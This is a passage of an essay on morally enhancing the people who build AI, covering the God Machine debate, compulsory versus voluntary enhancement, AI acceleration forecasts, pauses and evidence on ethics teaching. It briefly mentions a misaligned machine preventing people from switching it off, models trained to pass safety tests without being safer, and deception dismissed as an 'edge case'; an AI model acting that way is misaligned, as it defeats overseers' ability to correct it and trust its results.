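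Persson and Savulescu now say that the God Machine is not moral enhancement in their sense, because it takes away the ability to do wrong without improving anyone's motives. Harris accused them of contradicting themselves. In *Enharrisment* (2016), they reply that they were discussing both moral enhancement, which need not reduce freedom, and the God Machine, which does. They maintain that using the machine might still be right, because freedom competes with other values such as well-being. In an earlier passage quoted by Specker and colleagues, they argue that the absence of victims would outweigh the loss of freedom.

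They are surely right that a victim's life matters more than a would-be murderer's freedom, but the machine also affects people who would never consider murder. Sparrow makes this point in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, using the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree if they are at somebody else's mercy. A slave whose kindly master never interferes with him is still a slave, because the master could interfere at any time. Similarly, the woman in the locked room may not mind that she can't leave, but she should care who has the key. The God Machine has the same kind of power over everybody.

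Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review what the machine prevents. However, some acts, such as killing innocent people, would always be forbidden. If the members were about to vote to allow one of these acts, the machine would change their minds, so it would control the assembly on the most serious questions.

This would be a nearly self-defeating response to AI risk. A computer with access to every mind would be the most dangerous AI system anyone could build, and if its aims were slightly wrong, it might prevent people from deciding to switch it off. Persson and Savulescu do not expect such a machine in the foreseeable future and use it only to test people's intuitions. Even as a thought experiment, it has little in common with misalignment, because a developer who releases a misaligned model in good faith has no wicked intention to detect. The machine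 could stop her only if it already knew that the model was dangerous, in which case it could just warn her.

### Little Alex

The ability to do wrong may still be worth something, even if other values can outweigh it. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller calls this the "Little Alex" problem, after the character in Burgess's *A Clockwork Orange*. The novel's prison chaplain wonders whether a man who chooses evil might in some way be better than one who has had goodness imposed on him. In *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable* (2017), Hauskeller admits that a world without moral evil hardly seems worse than one in which people freely do evil. Calling the world without evil worse seems to imply that the bad can be better than the good, but he defends this paradoxical view anyway.

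John Danaher objects that Hauskeller treats freedom as good in itself. He thinks it is more like a catalyst that makes good things better and bad things worse. For instance, a gift may mean more if the giver could have kept the money, and a murder may be more terrible if the killer could easily have refrained. If he is right, Alex's freedom does nothing to redeem his violence. Danaher also doubts that moral enhancement would take away freedom.

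His view seems more plausible for decisions about AI. If an executive knowingly risks millions of lives to beat a rival to market, it is no consolation that she did so freely. But freedom still has value on the catalyst view, because if nobody at her company could choose recklessly, her colleagues' careful choices would lose some of their value. That loss would be real, but small compared with millions of deaths.

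### Should it be compulsory?

Worries about freedom are easier to answer if people choose moral enhancement voluntarily, but those who most need it are the least likely to want it. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu gave this as a reason to make safe and effective moral enhancement obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water. Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, note that Persson and Savulescu have since avoided a firm position on compulsion.

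Rakić and Ćirković want moral bioenhancement to be voluntary. They see extinction and totalitarian rule as the two great dangers, since a government might impose totalitarian rule to prevent extinction. They hope people will avoid both by choosing to become morally better. They regard freedom as so central to being human that losing it is already a degree of existential harm, so compulsory enhancement would cause some of the damage it was meant to prevent. They also warn that the longer a means of repression exists, the more likely it is to cause disaster. If a compulsory programme had a 1% chance of being abused each year, the chance of abuse within 50 years would be about 39%.

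If moral enhancement is voluntary, some people may refuse it. Walter Glannon describes moral enhancement as a collective action problem because it fails if too many people opt out. People who opt out might also exploit those who take part. The earlier prisoner's dilemma illustrates this. Two cooperative players get 3 each, two selfish players get 1 each, and when a selfish player meets a cooperative one, the selfish player gets 5 and the cooperative one gets 0. Suppose enhancement makes 90% of people kind enough to always cooperate, the other 10% never do, and people meet at random. A kind person then gets 2.7 on average and a selfish one gets 4.6. The incentive to opt out grows as more people accept enhancement.

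If kind people can instead recognise selfish ones and refuse to cooperate with them, the kind get 2.8 on average and the selfish get only 1. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen people's sense of justice as well as their altruism, and a stronger sense of justice might make people less willing to tolerate cheats. But cheats try to avoid detection, so enhanced people would still need some way to check what others were doing.

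Making enhancement compulsory would stop people from opting out, but only if the people in charge applied it to themselves and didn't abuse it. Sparrow thinks a government that could alter motives would be tempted to make its citizens docile, which is probably easier than making them act for the right reasons. He contrasts this with moral education, where a teacher should be able to justify what she teaches and a pupil's argument may change the teacher's mind. Someone who alters a person's motives with a drug only needs the drug to work. Sparrow admits that people who choose to take such a drug may become more autonomous, and writes that at worst an earlier self tyrannises a later one.

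Sparrow argues that a country would need strong democratic institutions and educated citizens who respect one another's rights before it would be wise to trust its government with such methods. He thinks such a country would probably not need moral enhancement. His warning about docility is convincing, but this conclusion is doubtful, because AI companies race each other in democracies too.

### Whose idea of "better"?

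Any programme of moral enhancement needs some view of what counts as morally better. DeGrazia suggests that public policy should stick to improvements that all reasonable moral outlooks would accept. Socialists and libertarians disagree about taxes, but they can agree that sadism, prejudice against outsiders, violent impulses and weakness of will are moral defects. Adults choosing for themselves could go further. A progressive might want more compassion for the needy, and a conservative a stronger sense of personal responsibility. DeGrazia concedes that it is hard to say what makes an outlook reasonable without assuming the answer.

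DeGrazia's list of agreed moral defects would be useful for some AI risks. It includes an unwillingness to find common ground when everyone loses by failing to compromise, which fits a race to develop AI rather well. But many disagreements about AI have other causes, including the one between Amodei and Häggström about whether Anthropic should stop. A drug that made Anthropic's staff more cautious would favour Häggström's side, while one that made them more concerned about patients waiting for new medicines might favour Amodei's, so whoever chose the drug would be deciding company policy.

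Moral theories also disagree about what counts as moral improvement. Sparrow observes that someone who judges actions by their results may be satisfied if a drug leads to fewer murders. A follower of Kant would want people to act for reasons they accept, in both new and familiar situations. Sparrow adds that few drugs could make people brave only in a just cause.

Improving how people reason may be less controversial than deciding what they should conclude. A treatment or a course of training might help them follow a long argument, notice when self-interest is affecting their judgement, or stay calm enough to listen. This is close to the general cognitive enhancement that Harris recommends. People who reason better may still disagree, and nobody has to settle in advance who is right. But this isn't neutral either, because somebody has to decide whether special concern for one's own country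 is a bias to correct or a duty to respect. Better reasoning may also fail to change what people do. Rakić and Ćirković point out that someone might come to understand that racial prejudice is wrong without becoming motivated to act accordingly.

Rakić and Ćirković also provide an example of how dangerous it could be to certify anyone as morally superior. They hope to create "post-persons", whose better judgement and motives would give them a higher moral status than present-day humans. They argue that post-persons would probably not want to harm ordinary people. But if post-persons did consider it right to wipe out ordinary people, Rakić and Ćirković think this judgement would have to be morally better than ordinary people's wish to survive. This doesn't follow, because someone whose moral judgement is better in general can still be wrong about a particular case, and a mistake in this case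 would be catastrophic.

Sparrow has a more mundane fear, that dictators and oligarchs will use a bogus science of moral enhancement to argue that they deserve to rule.

### Enhancement as a condition of employment

Suppose a government allowed only morally enhanced people to control the most powerful AI systems. A few hundred engineers, executives and board members would have to take a safe, effective drug that strengthened their self-control and concern for strangers. This proposal is much more limited than enhancing humanity, and it has some logic. Special safeguards already apply to pilots and doctors, as Persson and Savulescu mention.

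The staff could still choose to do wrong and act on that choice, but they would be less tempted to. They would be about as free as their most conscientious colleagues, so the "freedom to fall", meaning the freedom to do wrong, is not the main problem here.

Consent is more difficult. Pugh counts enhancement as non-consensual if people accept it because of a coercive proposal, and whether a condition of employment is coercive depends on the alternatives. An applicant who turns down the job is no worse off than before, but an engineer who has worked there for ten years and would lose her career by refusing faces something much more like a threat. If only one laboratory required the drug, she could join a competitor, but the least scrupulous laboratory might then end up with everyone who had refused. If every laboratory required it, specialists would have to take it or leave the field. The requirement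 therefore offers less protection when people can refuse it more freely.

Someone would also have to choose the drug. If the company did, its executives might prefer one that made engineers agreeable. Rakić and Ćirković worry that genetic screening for important positions could be used to suppress discontent and critical thought, and compulsory treatment would carry the same danger. If an engineer opposed a release, her managers might take her doubts as a sign that she needed a higher dose. A public body could choose the drug instead, but it would then have great influence over the people who control AI.

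Governments already vet people for sensitive posts. They may look into an applicant's criminal record, debts and foreign contacts, and repeat the checks while she holds the post. This is intrusive too, but vetting selects people without altering them, so it doesn't change the motives of someone who fails it or later leaves the job.

Vetting can be unfair in a different way, by rejecting harmless people. Suppose 3 people out of 300 are dangerous, and vetting catches 80% of dangerous people but wrongly rejects 5% of the others. It would exclude two or three dangerous people and about fifteen harmless ones. Giving all 300 a moral enhancement drug would avoid those wrongful rejections, but it would protect the public only if the drug worked on the three dangerous people, who would have the most reason to avoid taking it.

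Enhancement could help decent employees who give in too easily, since vetting would neither exclude nor change them. A laboratory could offer an enhancement drug confidentially to anyone who asked, through doctors who did not report to management. Copying a powerful model should still require two people, whether or not either had taken the drug.

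## Could human enhancement arrive before advanced AI?

Nobody has developed a drug for moral enhancement, so no laboratory could offer one to its staff today. In 2008, Persson and Savulescu thought that moral enhancement on the necessary scale was unlikely to become possible soon, but they were writing mainly about dangers that might take decades to grow. Some forecasters now expect AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, so it matters a lot how long moral enhancement would take to develop.

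### Science as both danger and remedy

Fenton pointed out in *The perils of failing to enhance* that the argument for moral enhancement seems circular. People need to become better because scientific progress is giving the wicked more powerful weapons. But any drug or genetic change that made people better would require a great deal of scientific progress, which would bring those weapons closer. Persson and Savulescu had admitted that such enhancement "could only be effected if significant scientific advances were made".

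Fenton thinks Persson and Savulescu exaggerate the danger of scientific progress and undervalue its benefits. They compared it to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and said it would be almost crazy to enter. Fenton replies that the gain is small only for people who are already well off. Someone with an untreatable disease or failing crops could gain enormously. Holding science back might also be fatal, for example if only cleverer scientists could find a way to stop climate change.

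In their reply, Persson and Savulescu defend giving special weight to even a very slight risk of a major catastrophe. That may be right, but it doesn't answer the circularity objection. *The current debate*, a 2012 paper that considers their reply largely successful, notes that they left it unanswered and proposes combining cognitive and moral enhancement.

The circularity is weaker for AI than for science as a whole, because a government could limit the training of powerful AI models and still let psychiatrists run trials of serotonin drugs. It becomes stronger again if the psychiatrists need powerful AI to finish in time.

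Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, describe a "spinning wheel of delays". If cognitive enhancement has to wait for moral enhancement, and moral enhancement has to wait for discoveries that cognitively enhanced scientists could make sooner, both will be delayed. They would first give cognitive enhancement only to researchers working on moral enhancement, after psychological screening for anyone who might want mass destruction. Once the researchers had developed a safe and effective moral enhancement, anyone could choose to have it, and only those who did could have cognitive enhancement too.

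Gordon and Ragonese accept that the screening could fail or the enhancers could leak, but they consider these risks smaller than that of doing without moral enhancement. Keeping the group small helps even without screening. If one person in a million wanted to destroy the world, a randomly chosen team of a thousand would have only a 0.1% chance of including such a person.

This would break the circle if there were cognitive enhancers strong enough to speed up research and a government could control who got them. AI has made the plan partly obsolete, because it already makes many researchers faster and companies sell it to the public without requiring customers to improve morally first.

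### Flawed people choosing the remedy

In the blog post *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*, Andersson raises a more political circular problem. If people are too morally deficient to manage modern technology, the same people would have to design the enhancement programme. Any rules they wrote beforehand would reflect their deficiencies. If they enhanced people first and wrote the rules later, an institution with the same faults would still have to supervise the treatment.

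Some readers who commented on the post were not convinced. One argued that fallible people aren't necessarily bad. If they decide well most of the time and fail catastrophically only once in a while, they can use their good judgement to design a remedy. Another suggested that if proof of treatment helped applicants become teachers, doctors or police officers, many people would take it for selfish reasons, and it could do a lot of good without reaching everyone. Someone else replied that employers might prefer loyalty to morality.

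These answers show that imperfect people could start such a programme, but they would need time to agree on it. Voters would have to want it and legislators to fund it.

### Waiting for children to grow up

Genetic selection is the slowest biomedical method, but it could in principle produce the largest changes. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation can already have their embryos tested and choose among them. To select for a trait such as self-control, a clinic would combine many small genetic influences into a score for each embryo and implant the one that scored highest.

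The gain depends on the number of embryos and on how well the score predicts the trait. If the score accounts for a share R² of the differences between people, choosing the best of n embryos raises the trait by an average of about

i(n) × √(R²/2)

standard deviations. Here i(n) is how far the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve lies above the mean, on average, which is 1.54 for ten draws. The division by 2 allows for the fact that embryos with the same parents differ less than unrelated people do. Suppose a score accounted for 2% of the differences in self-control, which is an invented figure. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then add about 0.15 standard deviations, half the effect of g = 0.3 considered earlier for brain stimulation.

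Larger gains would require repeated selection. Researchers would turn cells from the best embryos into new eggs and sperm, combine them and select again, without waiting for a generation to grow up. Scientists have made eggs and sperm from other mouse cells but have not yet done so reliably with human cells. Researchers would also need much larger genetic studies, and some versions of the plan would require editing many genes at once without causing damage. Selecting for moral traits would be harder still, because a genetic study of honesty, for example, would need a good measure of honesty in hundreds of thousands of people.

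Clinics might plausibly be able to use these techniques on a large scale in another 15 to 30 years. The children would then need about 20 years to grow up, and some time after that to achieve anything. They could therefore start to make a difference in roughly 40 to 50 years, between about 2066 and 2076.

Supporters of this research accept that it may come too late. *FAQ*, a defence of reprogenetics (the use of genetic technology in reproduction), concedes that the method is almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, comes within 15 years. But it argues that nobody should be confident AGI will come that soon.

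### How soon advanced AI might come

Some of the best evidence on the current pace of AI development comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

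The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Including models from other laboratories lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more research work a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from both computing power and better methods, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra assumes two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and computing power is fixed, the rate of discovery grows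 with the square root of the work, so doubling or tripling that rate takes four to nine times as much work. Discoveries also get harder over time, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at about twelve times. No known drug increases a researcher's output by a comparable amount.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcast host Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of AI's success in mathematics. He thinks AI is even better suited to AI research, because laboratories can use a new method that works without a deep theory of why it does.

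Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation later, with a median date of 2040 in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He gives a 10–20% chance that AI will improve itself explosively over the next three years with a fixed stock of computing power, because he doubts that the feedback would continue for long enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance above 50%.

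Recent forecasts have sometimes underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. But even if Erdil is right, genetic selection would probably come decades too late.

### A drug for adults

Drugs are a better prospect because adults could take them as soon as they were ready. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of g = 0.3, a trial needs about 350 people, half of them on a placebo. With six months of treatment and another year of follow-up, the trial might take three years, including recruitment and analysis. A larger trial to confirm the result might take four years, and approval another year. An existing drug such as citalopram could therefore be ready for this new use around 2035. A new compound would first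 need several years of laboratory work and safety tests, so 2040 is more realistic.

| Method | Rough date | If AI matches all experts in 2030 | If full automation comes in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drug, new use | 2035 | 5 years late | 5 years early |
| New drug | 2040 | 10 years late | At about the same time |
| Genetic selection | 2066–2076 | 36–46 years late | 26–36 years late |

The dates for drugs are optimistic because they hold only if the first candidate works, and most drugs that enter human trials fail. Regulators also approve drugs for medical conditions, and ordinary moral capacity isn't a medical condition. The two AI forecasts describe different milestones, and some of the most important decisions, such as how far to let AI run AI research, will come before either milestone.

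A few people could start sooner. An executive could ask her doctor about citalopram tomorrow, but the existing trials give her little reason to think it would improve her decisions. Most of the delay comes from finding out what works, and there are too few AI executives to test a drug on them alone. Brain implants and signalling molecules could in theory be much faster than genetics, according to a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, but both would still need trials.

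### Could AI speed up the biology?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, suggests that rapid AI progress could bring medical advances that drastically extend healthy life. Researchers might also use AI to study how drugs or genes affect moral conduct. But AI would not shorten every step equally. If it cut the 15 to 30 years of genetic research to three, the children would still need 20 years to grow up. Even if AI designed a drug in an afternoon, a trial with a one-year follow-up would still take more than a year.

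Fenton's circle is also a problem for this hope. An AI system that could do decades of biology in a few years might be the kind of system that people were supposed to become morally better before building. A narrow system that was very good at pharmacology and little else would be safer, if it were capable enough to do the research.

AI-assisted biology looks more useful against value lock-in. If people survived the arrival of advanced AI and put off the largest permanent choices, they could use AI to develop enhancements before making those choices.

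### Pausing AI to enhance people

If enhancement can't catch up with AI, governments could try to delay AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, adopted part of this plan in 2023. It seeks an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity knows more, according to its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. A reader's comment on the update quotes a fuller version of the plan, in which countries prevent powerful AGI for long enough to develop human intelligence augmentation, uploading (running a human mind on a computer) or another way out of the danger.

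Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, considers augmentation necessary. In a remark quoted in another comment on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he doubts that present-day civilisation could solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because it can't tell real alignment research from bogus research. The same comment includes a reply from Wei Dai, a computer scientist who also favours a pause, partly to allow time to improve human intelligence and philosophy. Dai answers that if Yudkowsky is right, policymakers can't tell that he is, so campaigners should also give other reasons for a pause. This is another form of Andersson's circle, since a civilisation that needs enhancement may be unable to see why it needs the pause.

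These proposals mostly concern intelligence, and smarter people won't necessarily be more careful. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-founder of the Berkeley Genomics Project, wants to stop AGI development and engineer smarter humans to work on alignment (Doom Debates, *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies*, 2025). In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he considers the worry that some of them would build misaligned AGI instead. A firm pause would make that difficult, but they might help to end a weak one.

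The pause would also have to last until enhancement was ready. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have an 85% chance of lasting the eight years needed to test an existing drug, but only a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. If researchers had genetic enhancement ready after 40 years instead, the chance would be 45%. *New cause area*, an appeal for more work on intelligence amplification, makes a similar case for starting early. It estimates that even if AGI is likely within 15 years, reaching a way out in 40 years rather than 50 would reduce existential risk by something like a percentage point.

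Governments that maintained a 40-year pause in AI development would already have shown much of the patience and mutual trust that moral enhancement is meant to create. They might still need wiser people to decide when to end the pause. But they could also spend those years on alignment research and better institutions, which might produce results long before the first enhanced children grew up.

### Would enhanced people be aligned?

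Some AI researchers think this plan would replace one alignment problem with a harder one. A society that came to depend on a generation of extraordinarily intelligent people would need to be confident that they cared about everyone else. Humans want power and status, and clever ones can hide their intentions for years. Developers can copy an AI model, run it through thousands of simulated situations, monitor much of its reasoning, retrain it or go back to an earlier version. Nobody can do these things to a person, and most of them would be monstrous. A genetic experiment on character would also take about 20 years to produce a result, and if a tenth of the children turned out to be dangerous, there would be no decent way to undo the mistake.

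One answer is that enhanced children would still be human. They would grow up in families and could feel affection and guilt, while an AI system might have nothing similar. The objectors reply that people learn most of their moral values through culture and language, which AI systems can learn from too. Culture and language can teach an AI system what people value, but the system can know this without caring about it.

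The slowness of human development is probably a better answer. Enhanced people would gain influence over decades, so others could watch their behavior and change course before the next generation. They couldn't copy themselves, and thousands of people with different parents and upbringings would be unlikely to share one secret aim. These differences make it harder to ensure that they are all good, but also make a united takeover less likely.

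The objection is much weaker against modest enhancement. A drug that made an ordinary engineer as conscientious as her best colleague would not create a new kind of mind, and she could stop taking it. But Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen want enhancement to make people clever enough to solve alignment, and such a drug would not do that.

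## Does moral education change what people do?

Moral education needs no clinical trials and no pause in AI development, so teachers could start now. Harris prefers it to drugs partly because people have relied on it for millennia. He would raise children to avoid hurting others and to imagine having their own conduct done to them, then give them a general education and encourage wide reading. His main example is prejudice. He argues that people who dislike another race usually hold false beliefs about it, which education can correct. He credits education, public disapproval and legislation with a dramatic reduction in racism over the past hundred years.

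Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps against racism, but they object that knowing what is right doesn't make people want it enough to overcome selfishness or hostility to strangers. Harris can hardly deny this, since his own argument about freedom starts from people's failure to do what they know is right. Persson and Savulescu suspect that anti-racism is often a façade that gives way when resources run short, citing Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. They think weak motivation may also explain why morality has lagged behind technology since Socrates, "despite moral education". Specker and colleagues quote a 2008 passage in which Persson and Savulescu suggested that biomedical means might work faster and more thoroughly.

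The claim about speed now looks weak, since even an existing drug would probably not be ready for this use before 2035. The comparison with Socrates is not very informative either, because for most of the time since then, most people never went to school, and their conduct is weak evidence of what good teaching could achieve. But the gap between knowing what is right and doing it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make AI safer through education.

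### Good answers and good conduct

An AI engineer could write an excellent essay on honesty, sincerely believe that laboratories should disclose bad test results, and still leave one out of her own report. Studies of moral education often count better reasoning or better attitudes as success without checking whether people behave differently.

Reasoning about dilemmas is the easiest of these to improve. People taking the psychologist James Rest's Defining Issues Test say which considerations matter most in a moral dilemma, and they score higher if they choose general principles over self-interest or convention. In 1985 Andre Schlaefli, Rest and Stephen Thoma pooled 55 studies that used the test and found that programmes in which people discussed dilemmas raised scores by about 0.4 standard deviations. That is a respectable gain, but only on a written test. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer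 point out in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* that a 2017 meta-analysis of ethics teaching in the sciences, by Watts and colleagues, did not look at behaviour either, because almost all the studies measured reasoning, attitudes or knowledge of the rules.

The evidence on children's conduct is better. In 2011, Joseph Durlak and colleagues pooled results from 213 school programmes that taught social and emotional skills, such as managing anger and seeing another person's point of view. About 270,000 pupils took part. Helpful behaviour rose by 0.24 standard deviations and misconduct fell by 0.22. These effects are small, and many ratings came from the pupils themselves or their teachers, who may have hoped to see an improvement.

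Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethics professors behaved no better than other professors, though one might expect them to if studying ethics improved behavior. The comparison covered a wide range of conduct, including giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails, stealing library books and keeping in touch with their mothers. Philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, but they report eating about as much of it.

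These comparisons are not experiments, so they can't rule out that some people take up ethics because they find it hard to behave well, and would behave worse without it. A professor may also spend years on the foundations of Kant's theory without considering how she treats her students. Still, if decades of study make no visible difference, a short course for AI executives needs good evidence that it works.

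### What students bought for lunch

In 2017, Schwitzgebel and fellow philosophers Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer ran an experiment to see whether ordinary ethics teaching changes behavior. Cokelet and Singer expected students who studied the ethics of eating meat to buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

The experiment involved 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half read a ten-page article against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional film. The others did the same with an article on giving to charity. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from before and after the class for 495 of the students.

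In a second experiment, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*) taught 730 students about meat and showed half of them the film. They had receipts for only 113 of these students, whom they compared with 226 others who had not taken the classes. The table shows the share of purchases that contained meat, counting only purchases of at least $4.99, which are more likely to be full meals.

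| Experiment | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Studied meat | 52% | 45% |
| 2017 | Studied charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2019 | Studied meat, with film | 51% | 37% |
| 2019 | Studied meat, without film | 50% | 47% |
| 2019 | Neither | 52% | 53% |

Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, but many students seem to have cut down a little on meat. The effect of reading and discussion without the film is less certain. The drop from 50% to 47% could easily be chance, although the researchers found a barely significant fall, from 30% to 25%, when they counted purchases of every size. In 2017 they also gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. The teaching made no difference there, with about 10% of each group choosing a vegetarian meal.

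Attitudes changed more than purchases did, and the two were only weakly related. In 2019 the share of students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%. But students who held this view still bought meat in 20% of their later purchases, compared with 26% for the rest. In the 2017 data, the correlation between this opinion and the share of meals with meat was −0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in that share. An AI company that surveyed its staff after an ethics course would therefore learn very little about how they would behave.

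The change may not last either. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Jalil and colleagues, who gave economics students a roughly 55-minute talk on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of eating less of it. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

Deciding whether to release an AI model is a much harder case for moral education than choosing lunch. A student can skip the chicken without giving up anything important, can choose again the next day, and knows exactly which choice the lesson was about. Most philosophers who write about factory farming also agree on how students should change, but well-informed people disagree about whether a careful AI laboratory should stop or continue.

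Asking people for a larger sacrifice can backfire. After reading that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries instead of giving it away, students were less inclined to say they would avoid large luxury spending than the students who had read about meat. They may have resented the demand, or understood better how much it would cost them. Engineers might react the same way to a lecturer who told them to give up their share options.

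More encouragingly, 39% of students in the 2019 experiment anonymously pledged, when given the option at the end of class, to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The rate ranged from 5% to 79% across discussion groups. In one group, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. If conduct depends that much on the people in the room, training a whole team together may be more effective than sending its members on separate courses.

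### Does a professional code change developers' decisions?

Many professions rely on written codes of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code changed the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals with at least five years' experience.

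The participants imagined they had just become lead developer at a company. Half read that its culture was based on strong ethical standards. The other half read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations, such as whether to collect certain user data or report a colleague's misconduct. The code made no statistically significant difference to the decisions in any situation.

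One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Of the professionals who had the code of ethics, 43% were willing to write such software, compared with 38% of those without it. AI developers face a similar temptation, because they could train a model to do well on safety tests without making it safer.

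The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 27 percentage points or more in any one situation. It also measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. McNamara and colleagues note that several studies in other professions found fewer unethical choices among people who had a code of ethics, while others found no effect.

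Knowing about a real scandal may help more than a code of ethics. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen case, and none of them was willing to write the cheating software. They may have been more conscientious to begin with, or more afraid of getting caught, but teachers could easily test the idea by telling the story to randomly chosen students. The scandal also shows the limits of moral judgement, since some Volkswagen engineers raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities.

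### Ethics courses in computer science

Universities have added a lot of ethics teaching to computer science degrees in recent years, either as separate courses or as short modules within technical ones. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluations of this teaching use students' own accounts of their satisfaction, interest or awareness. At Harvard, for example, 85% of students agreed that a guest lecture had made them more interested in the moral issues it covered. Horton and colleagues found that first-year students reported more interest in ethics, and more confidence in handling ethical problems, after a module in a technical course. More modules in the same term did not raise their confidence further. Scores fell between terms, and another module brought them back to the earlier level.

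In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) developed a more rigorous questionnaire and gave it to two samples, of 474 and 464 computing students and professionals in the United States. People who had taken a course in computing ethics or professionalism scored higher on some measures of ethical reflection and confidence to act. They also believed more strongly that technology alone can solve problems. That belief could be dangerous in an AI laboratory, because a conscientious engineer who held it might think the answer to a risky model is a more capable one. But the survey doesn't show that the courses caused either difference, since people who already had these attitudes may have been more likely to take the courses.

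The job-search study by Abdalla and colleagues comes closer to measuring what people do. They surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, all from institutions that taught some AI ethics. They asked which companies respondents had applied to and which uses of their work would trouble them, such as military projects or invasions of privacy, and asked them to explain any answers that seemed to conflict. Most respondents put pay, location and workplace culture ahead of ethical issues. Those with moral objections to a company often said that every employer was as bad or that they needed the money. One said they would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness.

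These results don't prove that the courses failed, because there was no comparison group without ethics teaching. The respondents were also volunteers who reported their own applications. And a graduate who takes a well-paid job at a company she dislikes might still behave well there. But the students' explanations suggest that many of them could recognise the moral problem and needed something other than more teaching on how to recognise it.

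Nobody seems to have followed students into AI companies to see whether those who had studied ethics made better decisions. *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) calls it unclear whether classroom discussion carries over into professional decisions. In November 2026, *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) still listed a similar question, whether students apply the ethics they learned when they take later technical courses, as untested for theoretical computer science.

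### Training character

Some philosophers think codes and lectures fail because they present ethics as information. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that technology changes too quickly for fixed rules to cover every new case, so people need dispositions that help them act well in unfamiliar situations. Her twelve "technomoral" virtues include honesty, self-control, humility, courage and care. Like Aristotle, she thinks people acquire virtues through practice and good examples, much as they learn to play an instrument.

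AI ethics researcher Thilo Hagendorff applies this approach to developers. He proposes four basic virtues (justice, honesty, responsibility and care) and adds prudence and fortitude to help people act on them. Prudence guards against biased and self-serving reasoning, and fortitude helps people resist pressure from colleagues and superiors.

Hagendorff's two additions address faults that ordinary ethics courses tend to miss. The psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick use the term "ethical fading" for how people can stop seeing the moral side of a decision they are making. Euphemisms contribute to this, as does a series of small steps, each barely worse than the last. A team might call a model's deception an "edge case", accept it in one test, then accept slightly more in the next. Widder and Nafus found that software engineers also tend to see the consequences of their work as too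 remote from their own part in it. An engineer with prudence in Hagendorff's sense would notice these habits in herself and ask whether she would have accepted the latest result a year earlier.

It is much less clear that anyone can teach these virtues. No trial has compared developers trained in them with developers who were not, and a weekend workshop cannot provide the years of practice that Aristotle thought necessary. Workplaces also train people, intentionally or not. If a laboratory promotes whoever ships fastest, its staff will practise haste every day. Showing fortitude also carries a risk for employees, which depends partly on whether they have any protection when they speak up.

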